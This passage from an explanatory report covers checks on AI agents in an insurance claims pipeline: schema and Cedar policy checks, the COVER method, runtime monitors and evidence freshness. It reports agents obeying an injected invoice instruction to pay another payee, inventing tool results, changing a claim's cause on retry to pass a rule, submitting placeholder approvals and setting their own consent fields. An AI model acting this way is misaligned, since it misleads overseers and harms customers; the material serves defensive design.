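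The 83% also depends on how Rhodes counts mixed conditions. Rhodes counts 24 of the credit agent's conditions as judgments, but the rule set marks 20 of these as needing "both" kinds of grading, so only four are pure judgments. Opus called just one of those four checkable, so at least six of the seven shared errors must concern mixed conditions. If mixed conditions counted as checkable, precision would be at least 98%. Counting them as judgments makes sense for a pipeline that would drop the judge altogether, since the judgment half of each would then go unexamined. But splitting the mixed conditions further might have prevented most of the errors.

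### Testing the check instead of the label

Another approach is to write the check and test whether it works. Rhodes first compared each check with a language model used as a reference judge, on 173 conditions from the EU AI Act. The system accepted a check if it agreed with the judge on every case in a calibration set.

It accepted 43 conditions, of which 79% were truly checkable. But for 16 of the 43, all of them checkable, the judge's verdict never varied, so a check could match it by always returning the same answer. Of the other 27, 66.7% were checkable, hardly better than the 62.2% expected without any test.

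As agreement with the judge rose on the calibration cases, agreement on new cases rose from 30% to 77%. The share of checkable conditions did not rise steadily. It was highest in the top group, at 79%, but that figure includes the 16 conditions with a constant verdict. A check can match a judge by reproducing its rating patterns. If the judge rates every long disclosure adequate, code that counts words will always agree with it, even though deciding whether a disclosure is adequate still requires judgment.

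Rhodes then replaced the judge with a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify", which tests how the check behaves.

1. **Nomination.** The four models label the condition, and the conditions that all four call checkable go first. The written algorithm tries the others if the budget allows, although the paper's diagram sends them straight to a judge.
2. **Writing the check.** The system turns the condition into named slots for facts and a coded rule that combines them. For the insurer's reporting deadline, the slots would be the date of loss and the date of the report, and the rule would require a gap of at most 60 days.
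3. **Structure.** COVER rejects a check that merely repeats one slot. A slot named `loss_was_sudden`, with a rule that returns its value, would leave the whole judgment to whatever fills the slot.
4. **Groundedness.** Enough of the slots must come from fields that other software writes and the agent cannot.
5. **Sensitivity.** COVER changes the values in the slots, and the verdict must change in at least one case. A check that passes everything fails here.
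6. **Invariance.** COVER rewords the records with fixed templates, and the verdict must stay the same often enough to meet a set threshold.
7. **Admission.** A check that passes every test replaces the judge for that condition. If it fails one, lacks a field or crashes, the condition goes to a judge.

The consent field shows why groundedness matters. The credit agent must not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A check that reads this field can't verify that consent, because the agent writes the field itself. If the agent sets it to true without asking the customer, the check still passes. COVER therefore rejects the check even if all four models labeled the condition checkable.

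The home insurer would have the same problem if its payout agent filled in a field called `settlement_accepted`. A record from a separate e-signature service, which no agent can edit, would be a sound basis for the check. The insurer can ask who writes the fields used in any check, even if it doesn't use the rest of COVER. Using a field the agent can't write protects the check only from the agent, though, because a customer could still type a false date of loss into the web form.

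Another weak point in COVER is that a model fills the slots from the record before the code runs. Its checks are therefore not always strictly fixed, and they can give the wrong result if the model misreads a value. The same could happen with Singh and Bhowmick's rule on drivers' violations.

### How well COVER worked

Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 synthetic records of agent sessions. COVER admitted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly, for a precision of 85%. Requiring the models to be unanimous had admitted 41, 7 of them wrongly. COVER rejected five of those seven and admitted the other two, so its third error must have been a condition that the models had not unanimously nominated.

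COVER automates much less than unanimity. If every condition comes up equally often, COVER removes 27.4% of judge calls and unanimity removes 56.2%. COVER rejected 71% of the conditions that unanimity had admitted wrongly and at least 17 of the 34 (50%) that it had admitted correctly, but with only seven wrong admissions to test, the difference could easily be luck. On the half of the conditions that Rhodes had kept out of the tuning, COVER made one error in 10 admissions and unanimity made two in 19.

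The invariance test can't detect when a model is consistently wrong. One check was the rule `not agent_gave_restructuring_advice`, which puts a whole judgment in a single slot, and the model filled that slot the same way every time. Rhodes then had the model read each slot five times to see whether its answers would vary more for judgments, but they didn't. COVER also can't detect when a check covers only part of its condition. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its check covered one.

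The evidence is also narrow. The study has a single author, and the credit agent's rules include only 24 judgments, which leaves margins of error about 35 percentage points wide. A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. As a partial check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all leaned towards caution, so their tendency to lean in opposite directions on the regulatory text may not be general. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and Rhodes tested no frontier reasoning model. A current model may well sort better, but an insurer would have to test that on its own rules.

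### Sorting by people in advance

As Rhodes argues, whether a condition is checkable depends on the condition, not the case. The insurer can therefore sort each condition once, when it adopts a new policy wording, instead of asking a model for every claim. Rhodes doubts that people can keep up with regulation, which in the United States includes over a million binding federal restrictions, but sorting the conditions in one home insurance policy is a much smaller job.

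A model can still help prepare a fixed check. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models follow instructions, sorts 8,415 constraints from the instructions of 50 agents by whether code, a model or both should check them. GPT-4o proposed the method and wrote the check for each constraint, and people then reviewed every proposal. To check that an abstract has at least 100 words, for example, a model finds the abstract and code counts the words. This combination would suit many of the credit agent's mixed conditions.

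*TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections of coding agents, activates a check only after the check's verdicts match the expected labels. If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, the agent gets it as guidance. If a rule is ambiguous, the system leaves it inactive. An insurer can't leave an ambiguous exclusion inactive, so a person would have to decide claims that depend on it.

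People make sorting errors too. In the 40 agent systems that Weng and colleagues examined, developers relied on the prompt for 268 constraints that code could have decided. One trading system asks the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code only checks that the reply contains a tool call. People also disagree about which words are open to interpretation, though perhaps less than models do. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, 26 participants marked such words in legal texts, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.7. That figure isn't directly comparable with Rhodes's, because marking words is a different task from sorting conditions. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, propose having language models mark the words, but given Rhodes's results, an insurer should treat the models' labels as a first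 draft.

People can agree that code can check a condition and still disagree about what the code should contain. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately turned the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into formal rules. At first, only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, 26% to 53% did. Even a 60-day deadline needs this kind of agreement, because the count could start when the pipe burst or when the customer found the water.

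Lawyers who review the code may miss the remaining mistakes. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for law, reports a test in which French lawyers reviewed a coded piece of US tax law with a deliberate bug. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of the seven found the bug. The paper describes this as encouraging after a two-hour course, but the other five would have approved faulty code. The insurer should also run each new check on old claims whose correct outcome it knows.

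All this takes expert time. *Rules as Code and Large Language Models* (Soni and Kennedy, 2025) identifies the volume and complexity of law as the main obstacle to coding it by hand. The insurer can start with the most common conditions and leave the rest to a judge, because an unsorted condition requires a judge call but doesn't cause a silent false pass.

Some requirements need both a fixed check and a judge, and the insurer has to decide which prevails when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends never letting a model judge approve what a fixed check has rejected. Under the disclosure rule, a notice sent on the fifth business day would then fail for being late, however well it was written. A notice sent on the second day would still need someone to decide whether it left out a material conflict.

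## What do schema and policy checks catch, and what do they miss?

For requirements that code can check, the insurer needs a schema check to test whether a proposed payout is well formed and a policy check to test whether the agent is allowed to make it. A payout can pass both checks and still be for the wrong amount.

### From parsing to references

Validation begins with parsing, which turns the agent's text into data. A reply with a missing bracket, or with a friendly sentence in front of the data, fails at this point. The validator then compares each field with the schema. Here is a short one for the claim payout, written in JSON Schema, a common standard for such descriptions:

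```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["claim_id", "payee_id", "cause", "date_of_loss",
               "invoice_total", "deductible", "payout"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "claim_id":      { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "payee_id":      { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "cause":         { "enum": ["burst_pipe", "slow_leak", "storm", "fire"] },
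    "date_of_loss":  { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "invoice_total": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "deductible":    { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "payout":        { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 }
  }
}
```

The schema rejects a missing date, an amount in words, a negative payout, an unlisted cause and any extra field. Now suppose the customer with the ruined kitchen floor is P-118204. The intake agent swaps the last two digits of that number and reads the 4,200-dollar invoice as 4,800 dollars:

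```json
{
  "claim_id": "C-204117",
  "payee_id": "P-118240",
  "cause": "burst_pipe",
  "date_of_loss": "2026-03-03",
  "invoice_total": 4800,
  "deductible": 500,
  "payout": 4300
}
```

Every field passes. The insurer can add a cross-field rule that the payout must equal the invoice total minus the deductible. Standard JSON Schema can't express that subtraction, so the rule has to go into ordinary code. The rule would stop a payout of 4,300 dollars on an invoice of 4,200, but this proposal still passes because the payout agent correctly subtracted the deductible from a wrong invoice total.

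A reference check looks up the identifiers in the insurer's own records. If it only confirms that P-118240 exists, the proposal passes again, because that number belongs to another customer. The check has to test whether P-118240 is the holder of the policy under which claim C-204117 was filed. This catches the wrong claimant but not the wrong amount, because the insurer's database has no independent record of the invoice. To catch the wrong amount, the insurer needs a separate reading of the invoice or the figure directly from the repair firm.

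### Forcing valid form during generation

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output rather than rejecting it afterwards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it has assigned to the possible tokens. Before each choice, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero. When the model reaches the value of `cause`, it can choose only tokens that begin one of the four permitted causes. Unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing, the output parses and fits the part of the schema that the program supports.

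The program restricts only the form of the output, so it allows 4800 as well as 4200. It can also hide missing information. If the claim form gives no date of loss, a constrained model still has to write some date, whereas an unconstrained model might write "not stated", which the validator would reject. The schema should permit "unknown" as a value, and the insurer should send those claims to an adjuster.

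Tool calls still need to be well formed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The instructions named each tool but left out its parameters, so agents often guessed parameter names and the tools rejected their calls. When Gurram repeated the test for GPT-4o-mini with the parameter schemas included, malformed calls largely disappeared and accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

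### How far valid form is from correct content

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in the code of their 40 agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. For each, one model described what the call had to achieve, and another derived the necessary checks from that description without seeing the code. The researchers then compared those checks with the ones in the code, and human reviewers examined the results.

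At 82% of these places, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% had every check they needed, and the median place had a third. Almost all checks on replies were in code, yet 72% of the necessary ones were absent, incomplete or too weak. The programs tended to test whether a reply could be parsed, but not whether, for example, the proposed action was one of those available. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or clean up a reply and only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range.

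The 5.3% figure makes the systems look more dangerous than they are. Of 1,697 shortcomings, the researchers judged that 290 (17%) could let a harmful value take effect, and the missing check itself would have stopped or reduced the harm in only 114. Of the 1,407 they ruled out, 716 arise before the model replies, and other checks already stop the bad value in another 303.

Gurram measured how a single wrong value that still fits the schema affects an agent's results. Each model attempted the same task twice, and in one run a program replaced one argument in the first tool call, for example London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the replacement raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the models got two thirds of the tasks they solved in the unaltered run wrong. The agents could have noticed,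 for example, that the weather report was for Manchester and asked again, but they rarely did.

When three language models judged the same runs by majority vote, the measured increase in errors was only 2.5 percentage points instead of 22, because the vote also marked many of the undisturbed runs wrong. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect a wrong city more often, but a schema check will miss it because Manchester is a valid city.

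### Checking the record of what the agent did

To detect these errors, Gurram wrote a fixed check that examines the agent's whole run. It tests four things:

1. The agent called the tools that the task required.
2. The calls ran with the right arguments.
3. Any change the agent made, such as a new appointment, left the system in the right state.
4. Every value in the answer came from the correct tool result.

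The check can do this because most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments. Gurram repeated all 10,396 successful logged calls to these tools and got the same results, except for the dates in forecasts, which depend on the day of the run.

Three people had labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect. The fixed check could assess 85 of these, and it disagreed with the human majority on 18. Gurram compared each disputed run with the correct tool results, which supported the check in 16 cases and the human majority in none, while the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had instead described a plausible result.

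The three people had been unanimous on 91 of the 100 runs, partly because they all had the same inadequate reference, a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" with no temperature in it. Like the four agents with the January policy copy, they lacked the fact they needed.

Adding judges didn't help the models either. The three-model vote matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.41, while GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, reached 0.54 alone. The margin of error for that difference barely excludes zero. At least 16 of the human labels were apparently wrong, so matching them more closely doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the vote.

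The 16-to-0 result is limited because one person settled the disputes, nobody re-examined the 67 runs on which the check and the people agreed, and Gurram had looked at some of the same data while writing the check. The insurer can still use the method for its own arithmetic and database lookups. It would log every call and result, then have code confirm that each figure in the proposed payout appears in the right record.

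### Permission to pay

A policy check runs at the tool boundary, the point where an agent's request becomes a real operation. It answers four questions: who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource), and under which conditions. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has a place for each:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payout",
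  action == Action::"issuePayout",
  resource is Claim
)
when {
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.payee == resource.policyholder &&
  resource.coveredOnLossDate
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issuePayout",
  resource is Claim
)
when { resource.alreadyPaid };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. It refuses all other requests, which is called default deny.

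Suppose the payout agent asks to pay 3,700 dollars to P-118204 on claim C-204117. A program in front of the payment tool holds the request, loads the claim from the insurer's database and passes both to Cedar. The `permit` rule matches because the request comes from the payout agent, the sum is below 5,000 dollars, the payee is the policyholder and the policy covers the date of loss. The `forbid` rule doesn't match because nobody has paid the claim yet, so the program releases the money.

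Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay P-990001 instead, and the agent follows it. The `permit` rule doesn't match because the payee is no longer the policyholder, so Cedar denies the request. The insurer didn't need a rule about P-990001 or hidden instructions. If the agent later repeats its original request, the `permit` rule matches, but the `forbid` rule now matches too and blocks a second payment.

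The misread invoice still gets through. A request to pay 4,300 dollars to P-118204 is 600 dollars too high, but it meets every condition because the policy only sets out what the payout agent may do, and the agent may pay that amount.

Open Policy Agent is a more general engine that works similarly. As Kainan and Hershman explain in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the calling program sends it structured data and the engine returns a decision. With either engine, the insurer's own code must supply true facts and act on the decision. If the payout agent could set `coveredOnLossDate` itself, the condition would have the same flaw as the credit agent's consent field.

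### What checks at run time block

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) counted refusals at a boundary of this kind. Agents reviewed 300 invented corporate IT projects, each of which had to pass five or six reviews, called gates, on matters such as security, contracts and architecture. An agent could ask to approve a project conditionally despite open problems. Before granting the request, code checked whether the rules let anyone accept those problems and whether the agent had a mandate to do so.

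The code refused 466 of 864 requests from Gemini 3.8 Flash (54%), 40 of 394 from GPT-5.6 Luna (10%) and 14 of 216 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash (6%). Yet Gemini never wrongly approved a project in its final reviews. An agent can make many forbidden requests without causing harm if the check runs before the requests take effect. The invented rules are the only standard here, so these refusals were correct almost by definition, and the counts don't show how many false alarms an insurer's own rules would cause.

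Weng and colleagues added the missing checks for 38 weaknesses they had been able to trigger, writing a patch of between 1 and 366 lines for each. The original attack failed against all 38 patches and a variation of it failed against 35, but only 23 patches closed the weakness completely. Many of the other weaknesses needed judgment that code can't supply. The systems' existing tests could run on 19 of the patches, and all passed, which is modest evidence that the patches don't block legitimate work.

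Gurram's runtime monitor did much worse on false alarms. It applies simple rules to an agent's run without calling a model, stopping the run at the second schema or tool error and withholding any answer that contains a number no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 56% to 33%, as judged by a crude text comparison. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut it to 37%.

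Gurram's stricter check made the result look even worse. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of 475 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 331 tasks wrong and 144 right. The 186 tasks included 100 of those it got wrong (about 30%) and 86 of those it got right (about 60%). These rates are rough because GPT-4o-mini's results vary between runs. The number rule was the weak part, partly because it flagged list numbering and pieces of dates as invented figures. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduces errors for every model that calls tools.

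The monitor also failed to detect the swapped cities. It stopped 3.2% of the runs with a wrong but valid argument and 3.5% of the runs of the same tasks without one. An insurer could make the same mistake as the earlier claim if it reports only how many wrong payouts its rules stopped. It should also count the good payouts the rules stopped and compare the result with blocking at random.

### A verified policy and its target

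The Cedar rules for the kitchen floor are short enough to check by eye, but a real policy may have hundreds of rules that interact. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that writes such policies from ordinary text and checks them mathematically. It first builds a target, which consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not go beyond. If *F* is everything the floors contain, *C* everything the ceilings permit and *P* everything the policy allows, the policy passes when

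$$F \subseteq P \subseteq C$$

To build the target, a language model translates each requirement into a small Cedar condition. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each condition, and a program combines the approved ones into floors and ceilings. The model then writes the policy. Cedar's symbolic compiler turns the policy into logical formulas to check it for every possible request, whereas ordinary tests cover only the requests someone thought to try. If the check fails, the compiler can return an example of a request that the policy handles wrongly. If the model had left out the insurer's `forbid` rule, the example would be a second payment on a paid claim. The model gets the example and tries again, up to 20 times by default.

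Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 written requirements for which they had separately compiled a correct policy. It finished 197 policies, all of which passed their own targets, but only 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the correct policy. In the other 19 cases the target was wrong, so the compiler passed an incorrect policy. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy refuses, which is more dangerous than wrongly refusing requests when the policy controls access to money or medical records.

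Verification still helped, since the same model got 132 of the 200 policies right when it wrote them directly. But the proof covers only the step from target to policy. The reviewer has to catch errors in the step from requirements to target, and some are easy to miss. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that band members may download their album's tracks. The condition `principal.role == "band member"` looks right but admits the members of every band. An insurer that wrote `principal.role == "adjuster"` would let any adjuster approve any claim, including a relative's. Later checks can't detect this error because they all use the same vocabulary.

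A vocabulary can also be too coarse to express the rules. In a test with 208 requests based on the requirements of a medical records system, the policy the model wrote directly could represent 189 but decided only 51 correctly, because it used generic records and broad actions. AutoCedar's policy could represent 181 and decided 179 correctly.

Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with people approving the targets, so the 19 errors don't show how often a person would approve a wrong target. It could happen often, judging by the lawyers who reviewed coded tax law in the Catala test. The 200 requirements were also clearer than real ones, because a language model wrote them from structured specifications.

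### Perfect execution of supplied rules

Canale's test shows that fixed checks can work well when someone has already decided what counts as correct. A plain program reviewed the same 300 projects as the three agents, using the same written rules and table of facts, and passed all 1,700 gates. To pass a gate, a reviewer had to reach the right decision, list exactly the right problems and remedies, quote the supporting evidence and state its authority correctly.

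| Reviewer | Right decision at a gate | Gate fully passed | Every gate of a project passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 74.2% | 24.7% |

The program's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the generator that created the projects also supplied the program's rules and the reference answers used to mark it. The program didn't have to find any facts in documents, and the comparison leaves out the work of preparing those facts. The score does show that these decisions didn't require a language model once the facts were in a table.

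Gemini passed 95% of gates but only 77% of whole projects, roughly the result expected if gates fail independently. With a 5% failure rate per gate, a project with five gates would pass all of them 77% of the time, and one with six gates 74%. Results also varied between attempts. When Gemini reviewed 15 of the projects three times each, it passed every gate in 35 of the 45 attempts, but only nine projects passed all three times.

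However, Gemini made no wrong decisions at the 1,694 gates that Canale could score. All 85 of its failures concerned the quoted evidence. The scoring code required exact excerpts, and it rejected some only because Gemini had listed the fields in another order or written a number differently. When Canale accepted such variations, Gemini passed 99.1% of gates and 95% of whole projects. Most of the gap therefore came from false alarms in the check for exact excerpts.

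The check had similar trouble with DeepSeek. In the procurement reviews, it rejected 26 quotations from spreadsheet files, but 25 of them were exact copies of rows that DeepSeek had read. The check never compared the text because it didn't accept the source. An insurer with a check like this would send many sound claims to its adjusters over punctuation. Canale proposes that software copy the evidence into the record so that the model doesn't have to reproduce it, much as the payment system described earlier kept card numbers in a variable.

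### How the checks fail

The simplest failure is a missing rule. The Cedar policy for payouts prevents a second payment on the same claim, but it has no rule against a second claim for the same floor, so an agent that opened one could pay the customer twice. Default deny doesn't help, because the `permit` rule also covers the second claim. Weng and colleagues found that 15% of the checks the systems needed were missing from the code, and another 39% covered only some values or some routes through the program.

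Wrong rules are harder to notice because the check still returns a verdict. In the tool-use test, 360 of 945 tasks came with an expected sequence of tool calls that contradicted the request. If Gurram's check had relied on the expected sequences, it would have put the agents' accuracy at 27.5% instead of 46.8%. A check can also have the wrong rule for handling its own failures. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safeguard that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the call. The insurer's check would have the same fault if it treated a database timeout as "covered".

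A correct rule also gives a wrong verdict when its inputs are false but look true. Digital signatures only partly protect against this. As Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid signature proves who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true or complete. If the intake agent misreads the invoice as 4,800 dollars and that figure goes into a signed record, the signature is valid but the amount is still wrong.

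Sometimes the inputs don't include the fact that determines the right decision. Canale constructed two versions of a project whose 26 Word documents contained identical text. The versions differed only in a separate data file that recorded whether anyone had vetted the supplier, which changed the right decision from approval to rework. No human or machine reviewer who reads only the Word documents can be right about both versions.

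Other actions go through because nothing enforces the check. In every test run by Weng and colleagues, the policy engine in Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, correctly refused a forbidden click, but the code that performs clicks never read the refusal. Kainan and Hershman warn that rules loaded into an agent's own software fail in a similar way, because a session that never loaded them still produces its result. They recommend making the decision on a separate platform before the result takes effect. Both work for JFrog, which sells such platforms, but their argument also applies to the insurer, whose payment service should refuse any transfer that arrives without a fresh approval from the policy engine.

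An agent can also skip the tool and report a result anyway. In Gurram's tests, this happened in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Usually the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the surrounding program accepted the answer without running the call. A policy check on the tool then has nothing to inspect. The insurer can prevent this by rejecting any answer that comes with an unexecuted call.

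Finally, an output can have the features that a check looks for and still be wrong. A simple text comparison in Gurram's study accepted an answer if it contained certain words from the task description, such as the name of the city. By that measure, Gemini-2.0-Flash got 63.4% of tasks right. Under the full check, it got only 5.6% right, because it had called no tool in 94% of the runs and had made up many of its answers. In Canale's test, DeepSeek ran out of turns on one review and submitted a placeholder approval in the required form, although the network design should have been rejected under the rules.

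Retries make this failure more likely. Suppose a policy rule refuses payouts for slow leaks, and the insurer tells the agent the reason for each refusal. The agent may then change `slow_leak` to `burst_pipe` on its next attempt, and the claim passes. The agent should be free to correct formatting errors on a retry, such as a badly written date. If it changes a fact, the program should keep both versions and send the claim to an adjuster.

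## How can a system tell that its evidence and approvals still hold when it acts?

A policy check on the kitchen-floor claim confirms the facts only at the moment it runs, and those facts may have changed if the insurer pays three days later. Policy wordings and price lists usually go out of date over months, an approval can expire within days, and the record of what the insurer has already paid can change within seconds. Freshness checks detect the slower changes, and precondition checks detect changes in the last few seconds before payment.

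### Why age is a poor test

The simplest freshness check, which rejects any document older than, say, a year, can reject correct documents and accept outdated ones. For four decades, American courts followed the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision and deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, until the Court overruled it in 2024. In 2020, a one-year limit would have rejected a thirty-year-old guide to the doctrine that could still have been correct. A month after the ruling, the limit would have accepted a two-month-old guide that was now wrong.

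A freshness check has to compare each document with the date that matters for it, because the newest document isn't always the right one. If an insurer issues a new policy wording on 1 April, a pipe that burst on 3 March still falls under the old wording. But the limit on what an agent may approve should be the one in force on the day of payment.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how outdated documents change models' answers. It used 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. When a model answered a question correctly without help, it answered again after reading a document that had once been correct. With a plain heading and no instruction to trust the document, outdated medical guidance turned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's into wrong ones. When the prompt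 told the models to follow the document over what they already knew, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 right medical answers after reading one outdated document. Models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they use what they read but often don't distinguish current guidance from old.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the changes, official sources gave a clear date on which the old guidance stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document, question and answer options twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after, so it should have switched from the old answer to the new one. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When a sentence in the prompt also gave the date on which the old guidance ended, Qwen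 switched in all 50 and Llama in 47. When a small table gave the same information, both switched in all 50. Smaller models from the same families improved much less.

The dates alone didn't contain the answer, although Ahmed and colleagues treat the error as a failure to use information about time. A guideline from 2015 and a question from 2024 don't show whether anyone replaced the guideline in between, so the model had to have learned about the change in training. Both large models date from 2024, and newer ones may have learned about more changes, but no model will have learned an insurer's private price list. An insurer should therefore record the list's end date, so that ordinary code, rather than a model, can compare it with the date of loss.

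Favouring newer documents in the search is a weaker remedy. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the share of right answers overturned by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

### Validity intervals and supersession

A validity interval is the period in which a fact or document applies. Supersession links an old record to the one that replaced it. In the version of the example where the customer missed a premium, the insurer's records might look like this:

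| Record | valid_from | valid_to | superseded_by |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-101: policy in force | 1 January | 28 February | F-162 |
| F-162: policy lapsed | 28 February | (open) | (none) |

Each interval includes its first day but not its last, so only one record applies on any day. For a loss on 3 March, a query returns F-162, whatever the January copy in the claim file shows. The insurer keeps F-101 because a claim for a loss in January would still depend on it.

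A fuller version also stores the date on which the insurer recorded each fact. Suppose the policy had lapsed by 4 March, but the billing department didn't enter the lapse until 5 March. An approval on 4 March would have agreed with the records at the time. With both dates, an auditor can tell whether a mistaken approval resulted from a late entry or from carelessness by the approver.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that maintains such records automatically. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as a policy, its status and "in force". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, code closes the old record and links it to the new one. Comparing texts for similarity can't detect these changes, because two sentences that give a timeout as 1800 and 3600 seconds are almost identical. In a small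 labelled set, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original statement than restatements were (0.81 against 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match).

In Yadav's tests, a small model that had to answer from ordinary search results gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions. With MemStrata, the range was 0% to 3%. The evidence is weak, because Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata and each of the four test sets had only 20 to 30 scenarios, built from templates that suit the rule. The rule also assumes that the fact recorded last is the current one. If the customer uploads the January copy of the policy on 10 March, the rule replaces "lapsed" with the outdated "in force". To prevent this, the insurer should let only its policy database change a policy's status.

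Some facts go out of date without any new record contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, about a broken leg. In each of 400 such scenarios, the researchers asked models whether the old fact still held, posed a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made a request whose right answer depended on the change. The best model got 55.2% right overall.

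The home insurer would face the same problem if its policy required the customer to live in the house. If the customer emails in February to have all letters sent to another city, no field in the policy record changes. Supersession can't detect the possible move, so a model or a person has to infer it from the email.

### Tying a check to a source version

For the many documents with no stated end date, the insurer can record exactly what a check relied on and compare that with the current version. Suppose a check finds that the regional price list allows 4,200 dollars for a kitchen floor of this size. The program stores that conclusion with a digest, a short code computed from the text of the price entry. When a new list arrives, the program computes a digest of the same entry in the new list. If the two digests match, the conclusion stands. Otherwise, the check has to run again.

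*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) applies this method to coding agents, which often rely on notes from earlier sessions about what they have already verified. Its generated test programs had 96 behaviours each. When some of the values and logic behind those behaviours were changed, using one digest per file put about 88 of them in doubt, although the changes affected only about 17. EA-Graph avoids most of these false alarms by computing a digest for each item within a file, such as one entry in a table. Similarly, if the insurer used one digest for the whole price list, every new edition would reopen every pending claim.

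EA-Graph also has a third result, "unprovable", besides "unaffected" and "affected". It applies when a source has changed but the new content isn't available, and the agent should report it instead of guessing. The insurer would need this result if its supplier announced new flooring prices but hadn't sent them yet.

Hsu and colleagues compared these records with prose notes and with no notes in seven generated programs. The smaller model, Haiku, judged its earlier conclusions more accurately with EA-Graph in all seven. The larger model, Sonnet, made no mistakes with EA-Graph but often made none without it, so its results were inconclusive.

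### News that arrives after the decision

A file can be completely up to date when an agent approves a payout and out of date when the money leaves. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use six times to describe how this happens. For the kitchen floor they might be:

| Time | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $t_w$ | The plumber writes the report | 5 March |
| $t_v$ | The insurer last verifies the file | 9 March |
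| $t_d$ | The agent approves the payout | 10 March |
| $t_r$ | The bank's deadline for changes passes | 13 March, noon |
| $t_a$ | The money leaves | 13 March, evening |
| $t_e$ | The insurer learns whether the payout was right | 20 March |

If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the money leaves is

$$P = e^{-\lambda (t_d - t_v)} \times e^{-\lambda (t_a - t_d)}$$

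If λ is 0.02 per day, about 2% of files change in a relevant way each day. One day passes between verification and approval and roughly three between approval and payment, which gives 0.980 × 0.942 = 0.923. If the insurer verifies the file at the moment of approval, the first factor becomes 1, but the result still can't rise above 0.942. Out of 10,000 approvals, about 580 would rest on something that had changed. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling. It falls with each additional fact that a decision depends on. The constant rate is a simplification, since changes to a claim tend to cluster around events such as an inspection.

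To test the theory, Merimi and colleagues generated three streams of 110, 75 and 128 fictional decisions and used five models. In each decision, the model had chosen the better of two options, such as two restaurants or two trains, between three hours and three days before the user would act on it. News then arrived, and some of it ruled out the chosen option. Without this news, accuracy was 45.5%, 36% and 50%, equal to the share of decisions in each stream that should have stood. This result was certain in advance because the test keeps the first choice when a decision gets no news.

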